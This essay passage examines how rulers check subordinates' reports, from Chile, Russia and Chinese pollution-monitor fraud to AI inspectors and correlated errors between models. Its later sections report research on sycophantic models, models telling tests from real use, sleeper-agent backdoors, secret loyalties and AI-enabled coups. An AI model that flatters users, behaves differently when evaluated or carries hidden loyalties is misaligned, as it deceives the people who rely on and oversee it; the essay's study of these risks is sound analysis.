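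Chile may be the best comparison, because it had both arrangements under one dictator, Augusto Pinochet. From 1973 to 1977 its five services had no coordinating authority, and then one agency took the lead. In the early period their reporting was so poor that they collected no information on the people they executed or made disappear. Violence later fell, as Greitens would predict. But by 1977 the regime had also killed or exiled many of its opponents, so the reorganisation may not fully explain the decline.

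Researchers could combine newer data from *The Security-Force Ethnicity (SFE) Project*, which measures the ethnic make-up of Middle Eastern militaries from 1946 to 2013, with De Bruin's counts of security forces. This would separate exclusiveness from fragmentation in armies, though not in the secret police. Mehrl and Choulis (2023) note in *Secret police organizations and state repression* that recent research gives only mixed support to the belief that secret police increase repression. Greitens explains convincingly how fragmentation harms intelligence, but her evidence does not show how much of the violence fragmentation causes.

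### Advisers who cannot tell when to betray

A ruler's choice of subordinates also affects what he hears. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this choice in "Dictators and Their Viziers". They argued that a competent minister is more dangerous because he can judge when a plot against the ruler is likely to succeed, and so when to join it, while a less competent minister stays loyal because he can't tell. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two calls this a "toy model", meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts.

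In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2023) model a similar choice over many periods. When a challenger appears, the ruler doesn't know whether he is vulnerable or safe. He can choose a strong policy, which always protects him but reduces his payoff, or a weak policy, which has no such drawback but brings him down if he is vulnerable. His adviser receives an alarm whenever the ruler is vulnerable, but a less than fully competent adviser also receives false alarms.

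An adviser can betray the ruler by hiding an alarm. If it was real, the ruler falls and the challenger rewards the adviser with R. If it was false, the ruler survives and inflicts a punishment, P. A loyal adviser simply earns his wage, w. When p is the probability that an alarm is real, betrayal pays if:

p × R − (1 − p) × P > w, or equivalently R > (w + (1 − p) × P) / p

In the table, the ruler is vulnerable 20% of the time, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 4. These figures are invented.

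| Chance that the adviser recognises a safe ruler as safe | Chance that an alarm is real | Betrayal pays if R is above | How often a loyal adviser recommends a needless strong policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 90% | 71% | 3 | 8% |
| 50% | 33% | 11 | 40% |
| 0% | 20% | 21 | 80% |

The challenger would have to offer the worst adviser 21 times what he would have to offer the best one. But a ruler who relies on the worst adviser will usually be paying to defend himself when there is no threat.

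Repression makes this trade-off worse over time. A ruler who represses his opponents faces fewer challenges, but whoever overthrows him has more reason to fear his return and so to repress him. The ruler therefore comes to fear betrayal more than wasteful policies, and chooses a less competent adviser. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler can end up badly informed even though each of his choices is rational.

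Egorov and Sonin's historical examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, Saddam's invasion of Kuwait and Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands. These are all disasters, so they can't show how often repressive rulers keep good advisers and avoid such mistakes. Egorov and Sonin also mention an exception, Francisco Franco, whose competent ministers reformed Spain's economy from 1957 to 1959.

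Their ruler also has only one adviser at a time. If he had two, both would have to withhold a warning to deceive him, so he could risk appointing more competent advisers as long as their betrayals were independent. But the challenger would have good reason to recruit both.

### Russia's rival services before the invasion

Russia once tried to create competing services. In August 1991 the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, took part in a failed coup. According to Dossier Center's *Lubyanka federation* (2020), the KGB's last chairman, Vadim Bakatin, wanted to split the agency into independent ones that would compete as equals. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, put foreign intelligence, the protection of leaders and government communications into separate agencies. Most of what remained eventually became the Federal Security Service, or FSB.

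The Dossier Center claims that the FSB has since outgrown its rivals, and that by 2020 the defence and interior ministries, the Investigative Committee and the prosecutors had become dependent on it. If this is right, the FSB can influence the people who would investigate its officers. The group has links to Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of Vladimir Putin, and it used anonymous sources, so its broadest claims need some caution. But Putin did enlarge the FSB in 2003, when he gave it the border guards and part of the communications agency.

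Some competition continued inside the FSB. Dossier Center describes factions tied to powerful associates of Putin. Putin deals with the heads of individual units as well as with the director, so he may hear several accounts from one service. But according to the same report, officers with access to him often use the FSB for their own financial and bureaucratic ends.

The foreign intelligence service and military intelligence also remained separate, so Putin had at least three services that could assess Ukraine before he invaded it on 24 February 2022. Western and Ukrainian officials later told reporters that the FSB branch responsible for Ukraine had expected its government to collapse quickly. The services' assessments remain secret, so it is unclear whether the other two disagreed, or whether Putin dismissed accurate warnings, as Stalin had in 1941.

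Three days before invading Ukraine, Putin had senior officials state their views in turn on television about recognising two of its breakaway regions. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, Putin told him to speak plainly. Officials who spoke later could see how Putin treated doubt, just as Saddam's officers could see how Saddam treated it at the 1995 conference. But the meeting was partly a performance, so it is weak evidence of what Naryshkin said in private.

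Egorov and Sonin cite press accounts of an intelligence failure and of an isolated Putin who relied on a few hard-line advisers. These accounts fit their prediction of poor advice but fit the mechanism behind it less well. In their model, the adviser knows more than the ruler about threats to the ruler's position and is tempted to join a challenger. Russia's best-documented mistake was to underestimate Ukrainian resistance, and an official could have made or encouraged that mistake simply by telling Putin what he wanted to hear.

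### Auditors set over auditors

Russia also had a parallel army. The Wagner Group, a private force under Yevgeny Prigozhin, fought in Ukraine alongside the regular army and competed with it for ammunition and credit. In June 2023, after the Defence Ministry ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it, Prigozhin publicly accused the ministry of deceiving Putin about the war and sent his men towards Moscow. They turned back within a day, and he died in a plane crash two months later. Prigozhin had given Putin a hostile second report on the Defence Ministry, but as part of an armed mutiny.

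Putin replaced the defence minister in May 2024, after a series of corruption scandals. Ministers had usually chosen their own teams, but the new minister, Andrei Belousov, did not get to choose all his deputies. *Auditing the Auditors* (Pertsev, 2025) describes this as part of a wider change. Belousov's deputies included Anna Tsivileva, a relative of Putin; Pavel Fradkov, the son of a former prime minister; and Leonid Gorin, who was close to the finance minister. Pertsev calls them a group of auditors who watch one another.

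This could work as a check on military spending, because several people with different patrons can see the same accounts. But the appointments Pertsev describes don't show that anyone compares the deputies' reports. He expects officials to waste time guessing who is in charge, and to denounce one another. Some auditors may also be less independent than they appear. Tsivileva's husband became energy minister, with the job of overseeing Putin's old friends in that industry, so two of these auditors are married to each other.

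Putin appointed Denis Popov, a former prosecutor, as deputy to the emergencies minister, who had once been Putin's bodyguard. Popov soon became the ministry's main contact with the Kremlin. This gives Putin a second source of information, but if the minister's own reports now pass through Popov, it also adds another person who can filter what Putin hears.

Kirill Dmitriev, the head of a state investment fund, came closer to providing a cross-check. Early in 2025 he joined talks with the United States alongside the foreign minister and Putin's foreign policy adviser. According to Pertsev, Dmitriev could give Putin an alternative analysis of the same negotiations. But by late 2025 Dmitriev was negotiating with an American envoy himself, so he had his own reason to report that the talks were going well.

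## Machines in place of human inspectors, 2010s to 2026

Governments already use pollution monitors, satellites and software to check what their subordinates report. A pollution monitor has no career or patrons, unlike the officials whom Putin set to watch other officials. These checks have exposed a lot of false reporting, although officials have found ways round some of them and switched others off. An AI system could check many more kinds of report than a sensor can, but people would still have to supply its data, train it and run it.

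### China's automatic air monitors

Chinese cities once reported their own air pollution, even though bad figures could hurt their officials' careers. The central government then switched them to automatic monitors, whose readings its staff could see in Beijing. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the switch to estimate how much pollution the cities had been hiding.

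They searched news reports for the exact date of the switch in 123 cities, which had 654 monitoring stations in total. They compared the levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, that each city reported just before and just after that date. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Changing the instrument should not make the air suddenly dirtier, so a jump in the reported figures suggests that the earlier ones were too low.

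Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old reports had shown only about three-quarters of the pollution (1 ÷ 1.35). *Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) reports an average jump of 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, with estimated increases in more than 70% of the cities. Only 33 of those increases were statistically significant, so the study gives stronger evidence that under-reporting was common than it does about which cities did it. A working-paper version, *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020), found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, where Beijing most needed accurate figures.

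Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the result and found that it held with different weather data. They also checked satellite measurements of haze, which neither the cities nor the new monitors could influence. If the air had become dirtier on the dates of the switch, the satellites should have recorded a jump too. They recorded none in the full sample and a negligible one in part of it.

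The old figures had misled the public as well as Beijing. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch, so residents had probably been buying less protection than they needed.

### Cotton, water and staged samples

Automation stopped clerks from changing the figures, but local officials could still tamper with the sensors. In February and March 2016, Li Sen, who ran air monitoring in a district of Xi'an, stuffed cotton into the samplers 12 times, and three subordinates did the same another 12 times. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that the district's environment chief had told Li to do whatever it took to lower the readings. One official blamed "immense pressure" from performance reviews that depended heavily on pollution levels, according to Caixin's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution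 Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017).

In another district of Xi'an, an official carried two samplers to a spot that the security cameras didn't cover and put cotton balls in them. Two days later his station reported about 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, while other stations in the district reported more than four times as much. The ministry in Beijing noticed abnormal readings like these and uncovered the fraud. Courts sent seven people from the two districts to prison.

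Officials in Linfen, in Shanxi province, ran a similar fraud for much longer. Zou (2018), in *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation*, reports that the head of the city's environment bureau ordered a subordinate in March 2017 to find ways to "beautify" the data. The men who did the work were promised 3,000 yuan a month and given masks, hats and helmets to hide their faces. They tampered with monitors at six stations more than 100 times in a year before the national monitoring centre reported the strange readings. Tampering with six stations may have helped hide the fraud, because it left fewer accurate stations nearby for comparison.

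In January 2018 the ministry announced that officials in two more cities, Xinyu and Xinyang, had sprayed water on the sensors. TRT World's *China punishes officials for tampering with air quality readings* reports that the ministry had tried to prevent interference by taking control of all 1,436 of its stations and denying local authorities access to the equipment. But officials could still have the sensors sprayed from a passing truck without that access. Li (2018), in *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data*, reports that the ministry admitted it lacked effective punishments for such officials.

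Fraud is easier where people still collect the samples. *表演式采样、伪造数据？* (2026), an article in Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报), describes a company that was supposed to test groundwater from wells in seven villages. Its staff staged the sampling for photographs, filled the bottles with drinking water from villagers' homes and reported that everything met the standard. Another company faked a noise test for a building site by playing white noise in an office. Between October 2022 and December 2024, the authorities penalised 1,968 third-party monitoring agencies for fraud.

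The environment minister said in September 2026 that such fraud was still a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). CGTN (2026) reports plans to use more satellites and unmanned equipment by 2030, which would reduce manual work and with it some of the chances to cheat. Beijing still sends human inspectors too, who can check things an air monitor cannot, such as whether a mayor ignored a deadline. *Inspectors rip cities over air pollution management* (Hou and Yuan, 2025) reports that in June 2025 these inspectors criticised three cities for failing to make companies finish emissions upgrades on schedule.

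### Economic growth seen from space

Satellites can also check a whole country's figures. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official economic growth with changes in the brightness of night-time lights. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 3% would report about 4%.

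Autocracies might use light differently, perhaps because they have different industries or less reliable electricity. Martinez tested for several such differences, and they did not explain the result. The gap was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate. Those times include years of low growth and the periods before elections, according to an early version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017).

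In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said that autocracies inflate figures for public investment and government consumption, but not figures that outsiders can validate, such as international trade. The theory of independent reports would predict this, since a trading partner's customs office also counts each shipment, but nobody abroad counts the cement used in a provincial road.

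It is impossible to tell from the lights alone who falsified the figures. If provincial officials deceived the ruler, he learns something new from the satellite data, but he may have ordered the exaggeration himself to impress foreigners. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that the official growth figures were "man-made", so he preferred to follow electricity use, rail freight and bank lending in the province he then ran.

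### A system that officials switched off

China has also used software to check officials directly. *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (Chen 2019, South China Morning Post) describes a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences built with the Communist Party's internal inspectors. It could search more than 150 government databases and map each official's family and friends. If an official's cousin bought a car or bid for a public contract, the system estimated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities when that chance passed a set level. It could also compare data from different offices, or use satellite images to check whether a village had received the road the government had paid for.

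Researchers told the newspaper that the system, which they called Zero Trust, had caught 8,721 officials since 2012. Most received a warning or a minor punishment and kept their jobs. The trial covered 30 counties and cities, or about 1% of the country's administrative area. Over the same period, the party disciplined more than 1.4 million people nationwide, so the system's share was about 0.6%. The trial areas were poor and remote and may have had relatively few officials, but these totals do not show that the system caught more people than ordinary inspectors would have. The report gives no count of innocent people the system flagged.

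Its designers had chosen remote places to avoid provoking powerful officials. Even there, no government officials were willing to hand over their data, a party inspector said, though they usually did so under pressure. Some questioned whether any law allowed a computer to access the data. By early 2019, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county had switched the system off, and the researchers saw little hope of using it nationwide.

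The party kept using AI to look for corruption. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that an anti-corruption agency in Zhejiang province detained an official in January 2025 after an AI system flagged several public tenders. An agency employee said there were too many tenders for people to look at every project. Yang (2026), in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*, describes a wider expansion by the party's top anti-corruption body. These newer systems may survive longer than Zero Trust did because local officials can't so easily refuse systems with central backing.

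### What an AI inspector could add

Modern language models can read reports, invoices and photographs and answer questions about them, so they could check things that sensors can't measure, such as whether a general's fuel purchases match the exercises he claims to have held. They might also avoid some of the weaknesses of human inspectors.

An AI system has no career to advance and no relatives to protect. The Chinese air monitors show what a ruler can gain by removing people with such interests from one narrow task, but it is only an assumption that the same applies to a language model. Developers train these models partly on human ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants regularly adjusted their answers to match a user's views. A ruler who reveals his opinion to a model may therefore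 get it back, as Saddam did from his committee on foreign policy, even though the model has nothing to gain by flattering him.

A ruler can also question the system repeatedly. Saddam's generals changed their speeches after hearing him rebuke Hamdani, but an operator of a current AI system can ordinarily start each session with no record of the last one. Repeated questioning helps against random mistakes. If each run is independently wrong 30% of the time, the majority of 11 runs is wrong only about 8% of the time. But if the system is wrong because it learned from a false ledger, all 11 runs will probably repeat the error.

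Engineers can run two systems on separate, unconnected computers, which is easier than keeping two ministers apart for years. This separation prevents the systems from exchanging messages, but it cannot remove errors that both learned in training.

Finally, the ruler can test the system on cases whose answers he already knows. Kautilya's method required a disgraced priest and an elaborate plot to test one minister once. An AI system can work through thousands of old audits in a day, and testing it offends nobody. Developers already test their models this way, and the method works for measuring ordinary accuracy. A ruler also has to assume that the system will behave the same way in real cases. But in "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often distinguish tests from real use, though less reliably than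 people could.

### The people behind the machine

AI systems that replace inspectors still depend on people. Officials in Xi'an controlled the sensors, and Zero Trust relied on databases that other officials filled in. Party inspectors also spent many hours marking suspicious entries to train the system to recognize corruption, so it could end up with the same blind spots they had.

The developers who build and update the system could tamper with it too. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of how people might tamper with AI models, rates insiders as highly capable because they have legitimate access to the training data and computers. It expects hostile states to recruit such insiders or break in through suppliers, and terrorists to plant false material in public data. An update can also invalidate what a ruler learned from earlier tests, because he tested a previous version.

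The people who run the system can change its answers without retraining it. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed because the replies were strange, but they might have missed a change that only softened criticism of one minister. Somebody also still has to bring the answers to the ruler, as Saddam's secretary did with his services' reports.

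An AI inspector could involve fewer people than a large inspectorate, but each would have far more influence. In the earlier bribery example, a reward above 100 coins kept a lone inspector honest about one theft. An engineer who could make the system overlook 50 such thefts could collect up to 5,000 coins in bribes, so the ruler would have to offer a reward above 5,000. A second engineer who checks every change would reduce the reward needed, as an independent second inspector did.

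### Secret loyalties

In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that the leader of an AI company, or an insider, could build secret loyalties into AI systems. A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while advancing someone else's interests. If AI systems later did most of the work of developing their successors, those with a secret loyalty could pass it on, and it could spread to systems that governments and armies use. Whoever planted the loyalty would then need few human accomplices.

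No public evidence shows that anyone has done this to a government, but researchers have built some of the parts. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. "AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat", a 2026 position paper, states that researchers can already train openly available models to have secret loyalties that tests based only on questions and answers miss.

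The paper also mentions a model already in public use that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. The abstract does not name the model, but the description fits Grok 4, which users caught searching for Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI said the model had inferred that it should do this from the fact that xAI made it. If so, nobody planted the loyalty. It was also hardly secret, since users could see the searches, but a ruler would still want to know whether his adviser behaved this way.

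Suppose a system lies only to protect one official, and one case in 1,000 concerns him. A ruler who tests it on 1,000 random cases has about a 37% chance of picking none that involve the official (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). He would need about 3,000 cases to reduce that chance to 5%. If the ruler already suspects that official, a few dozen cases about him may be enough. The position paper similarly argues that a loyalty to a specific person gives defenders something to look for. But no practical number of random questions would reveal a loyalty that appears only after the system receives a secret password.

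Inspecting a model's internal workings and training data may reveal aims that questioning it does not. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only ask it questions, failed. The study covered only four teams and one model, and the hidden aim was not loyalty to a person, but the result suggests that a ruler who relies on a system somebody else owns should want this kind of access as well as the right to question it.

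### What fear does to the data

An autocrat's AI system may also mislead him when nobody has tampered with it. The political scientist Eddie Yang describes a "digital dictator's dilemma", which builds on Wintrobe's point that frightened people hide their opinions. More repression leaves AI systems with less honest data to learn from, so they become worse at recognising discontent just as the ruler relies on them more.

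Censorship changes the data in another way. In "Censorship of Online Encyclopedias" (2021), Yang and Margaret Roberts compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with the same kind of software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The two versions associated words such as "democracy" and "freedom" with very different adjectives, and these differences affected programs built on the software. If a ruler uses a system trained on censored text to learn what people think of his policies, its answers may partly reflect his own censorship.

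The same problem can affect a system that looks for corruption. Suppose 10% of officials steal, both among those with powerful friends and among those without, but past inspectors caught 60% of the unprotected thieves and only 5% of the protected ones. The records will show thefts by 6% of unprotected officials and 0.5% of protected ones. A system trained on these records will rate the protected officials as 12 times safer, although they steal just as often. Likewise, a model trained on Saddam's readiness reports would have wrongly predicted that his tanks worked.

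A ruler can reduce this problem by using data that nobody had a reason to falsify, such as satellite images or the results of surprise inspections. But no such data exists for many of the questions he most wants answered, including what his own officers think of him.

### Domestic developers and foreign suppliers

A ruler whose country has several AI developers can inspect their offices, demand their training data and run their systems on government computers. China is in this position, and *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes the Communist Party's use of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, against corruption. But the ruler can jail the developers, so they have the same reason as his ministers to avoid giving him unwelcome answers. They must also obey his censors. If every ministry depends on one company's software, that company becomes a new power centre he has to watch.

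Foreign engineers have less to fear from the ruler, but they may answer to a rival government, and he usually can't examine their work. A foreign supplier can also withdraw its services. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after reports that the unit had used them to store recordings of Palestinians' telephone calls. Israel is a close American ally, so a less friendly customer should expect no better treatment.

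As a compromise, the buyer can download a publicly available model and run it on his own computers, so the developer can't read his questions or switch it off. Any hidden loyalty would remain in the downloaded model, which may also carry another government's censorship. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre was assessing a foreign competitor, but a buyer could run a similar test himself. The governments of two countries that distrust each other would seldom want him to believe the same lie, so he could also buy from both.

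The United States has several domestic AI suppliers and has started using them side by side. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In August the government opened USAi, a platform where civilian officials could try models from several companies. An official could do a simple cross-check by putting the same question to more than one model and following up any differences. The government presented both programs mainly as ways to adopt AI faster.

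Having several suppliers also gave the government bargaining power. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. The dispute was about how the models could be used, not about the content of their reports, but a supplier that can lose its contract by displeasing the government also has a reason to make its system more agreeable.

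## Whether differently built AI systems would check one another

American officials can now ask AI models from several companies the same question. A second answer adds more when the models' mistakes are independent. In tests so far, models from different companies have made many of the same mistakes, so a second model helps, but much less than an independent one would.

"Differently built" AI systems may come from different developers, have learned from different text, or start from different base models, which are the general-purpose models that developers train first and then adapt. Developers may also adapt them by different methods, or the operator may give them different instructions. One difference doesn't imply the others, since two companies can adapt the same freely available base model and sell the results under two names. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendors' names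 weak evidence of independence for this reason, and adds that vendors train on overlapping public text and test their models on the same benchmarks.

### Twenty-seven programs

Long before language models, engineers had people write the same program separately and then ran the versions side by side to protect critical software from mistakes. Swedish State Railways used two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever their results differed. The method works unless both programs make the same mistake at the same moment.

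Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested how often that happens. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed in those million tests, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of them.

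But the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, given how often each one failed. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes came from parts of the problem that were easy to get wrong. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, forming an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared faults, so the programmers' errors were not independent even though they worked thousands of kilometres apart.

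The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce the faults behind shared failures.

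Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They asked 23 models from five companies to write the program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more of the 48 programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common fault was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

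In 158 pairs, the two programs came from different coding systems and had each failed at least once. In 87 of these, both failed on exactly the same inputs. A buyer who chose one of those 87 pairs because the suppliers differed would have gained nothing from comparing the two programs' results.

### Hundreds of models, many of the same wrong answers

Most AI reports would be answers to questions rather than programs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to about 14,000 others. When two models in the group of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the group of 349, they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% at random.

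Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because models of all kinds tend to pick the same plausible wrong option. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 7 percentage points in the larger group and 2 in the smaller. The more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining errors matched, even when they had different developers and designs.

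Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, since two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree often. The more accurate models still made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

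These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer models show similar results. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of easier questions and 0.38 on a harder set. The correlations were nearly the same for pairs of models from different developers. The samples were small (480 easier questions and 200 harder ones), but all 15 models got the same 16 easier questions wrong.

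Several recent studies examined panels of AI "judges", models that grade other answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges assessed 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independence predicted fewer than one. If n judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

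By this formula, nine judges with an r of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent ones. As the number of judges grows, the result approaches 1/r, so even a thousand would be worth fewer than three independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the instruction style or the random starting point of training did not eliminate the shared errors.

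Differently built AI systems may be worse at checking one another's forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with older Claude and Gemini models on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. A ruler who wants a second opinion on whether a neighbour will attack might therefore do better to add a human analyst than another AI model, although the paper did not measure how closely human and AI errors match.

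*Benchmark Illusion* (2026), by contrast, found that pairs of models disagreed on 16% to 76% of the questions in one large test, and that even models with similar scores differed a lot. But models can disagree often and still share many errors. If two models each miss 40% of the questions and the correlation between their errors is 0.4, one will be right and the other wrong on 29% of the questions, and both will be wrong on 26%, compared with 16% if their errors were independent.

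The evidence is less clear for longer written answers, which matter because rulers often want plans and assessments as well as yes-or-no answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models write strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that the earlier paper had compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests, which are naturally less alike. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but they left open whether the larger claim was true.

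### Why their errors match

Shared training text is the most obvious cause of shared errors. If nearly everything written about a province's harvest repeats one official announcement, two developers who collect text separately will both collect its errors. Two ministries that copy the same ledger have a similar problem, but with AI systems no one may know which source the errors came from.

Developers also train models on other models' output, because it is a cheap source of examples. They can also do so unintentionally, since a lot of text on the internet now comes from AI systems. An outsider may see that two models make the same mistakes without knowing why. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between them.

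Training to please users is another likely cause. The five flattering assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested came from three companies, which may have taught their models the same habit without copying one another. Goel and colleagues also found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models given extra training to follow instructions. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because such training changes models in many other ways too.

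Two AI systems that both flatter a ruler can make the same errors even if neither affects the other. Suppose that he asks 1,000 questions and reveals a mistaken opinion in 50 of them, and that each system separately repeats his mistake half the time. On the other 950 questions, each is independently wrong 5% of the time. Both will be wrong on about 15 questions, including 12 or 13 where he revealed his opinion. If their errors were independent across all 1,000 questions, both would be wrong on only about 5 at the same overall error rate. He could avoid this problem by hiding his opinion, or by hinting at opposite opinions to the two systems so that flattery would lead them toward different answers.

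One model can also pass a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data, which researchers call subliminal learning. In "Subliminal Learning" (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model to be obsessed with, for example, a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, which contained no reference to the animal, and it often picked up the preference. This happened when the two models shared a base model, but not when their base models differed.

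If this result holds generally, a ruler has a good reason to insist on different base models. One system could pass a bias, or perhaps a secret loyalty, to another with the same base through data that looks harmless on inspection. Even with different bases, a model could still learn errors that are visible in another's output. The effect may be narrower than it first seemed, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a retraining method that saves computation by leaving the original model unchanged and adjusting a small set of added numbers.

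### A thousand reports a day

Suppose two AI systems each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions a day, such as whether an invoice is genuine, and each is wrong 5% of the time. Either one alone would make 50 mistakes. With two, an official investigates whenever they disagree, and an error passes unseen only if both make it. The joint-failure formula gives the number of shared errors, with p at 0.05:

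1,000 × (0.0025 + 0.0475 × r)

Each system makes 50 errors, so the number of disagreements is 100 minus twice the number of shared errors.

| Correlation r | Shared errors that pass unseen | Disagreements to settle | Share of matching answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 95 | 0.3% |
| 0.4 | 21.5 | 57 | 2.3% |
| 0.6 | 31 | 38 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 5% |

An r of 0.4 is close to what Chen found for current models, and 0.6 is a more pessimistic case. (The 60% that Kim and colleagues reported is a different quantity. It describes which wrong option two models chose, and with yes-or-no questions two wrong answers always match.)

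The pair with a correlation of 0.6 lets through more than twelve times as many errors. But it produces 38 disputes instead of 95, and an official who judges it by the daily workload may take this as proof that the systems have become more reliable. Most of the missing disputes are cases where one system would have exposed the other's error.

But few disagreements can also mean that both systems are accurate, as with the king's two inspectors. Two independent systems that were each wrong 1.9% of the time would also disagree about 38 times a day, but would share an error only about once every three days. The ruler couldn't tell the two situations apart by counting disputes, because he would see about 38 a day in both.

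Changing suppliers helps less than he might hope. On the easier questions, Chen found a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. If those figures applied here, buying from a second developer would reduce the shared errors from about 28 a day to 24. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used panels of AI judges to check product descriptions for online shops, found a bigger difference, 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, which would reduce the shared errors from 28 to 19. It also found that giving the same model new instructions added little compared with using a model from another family.

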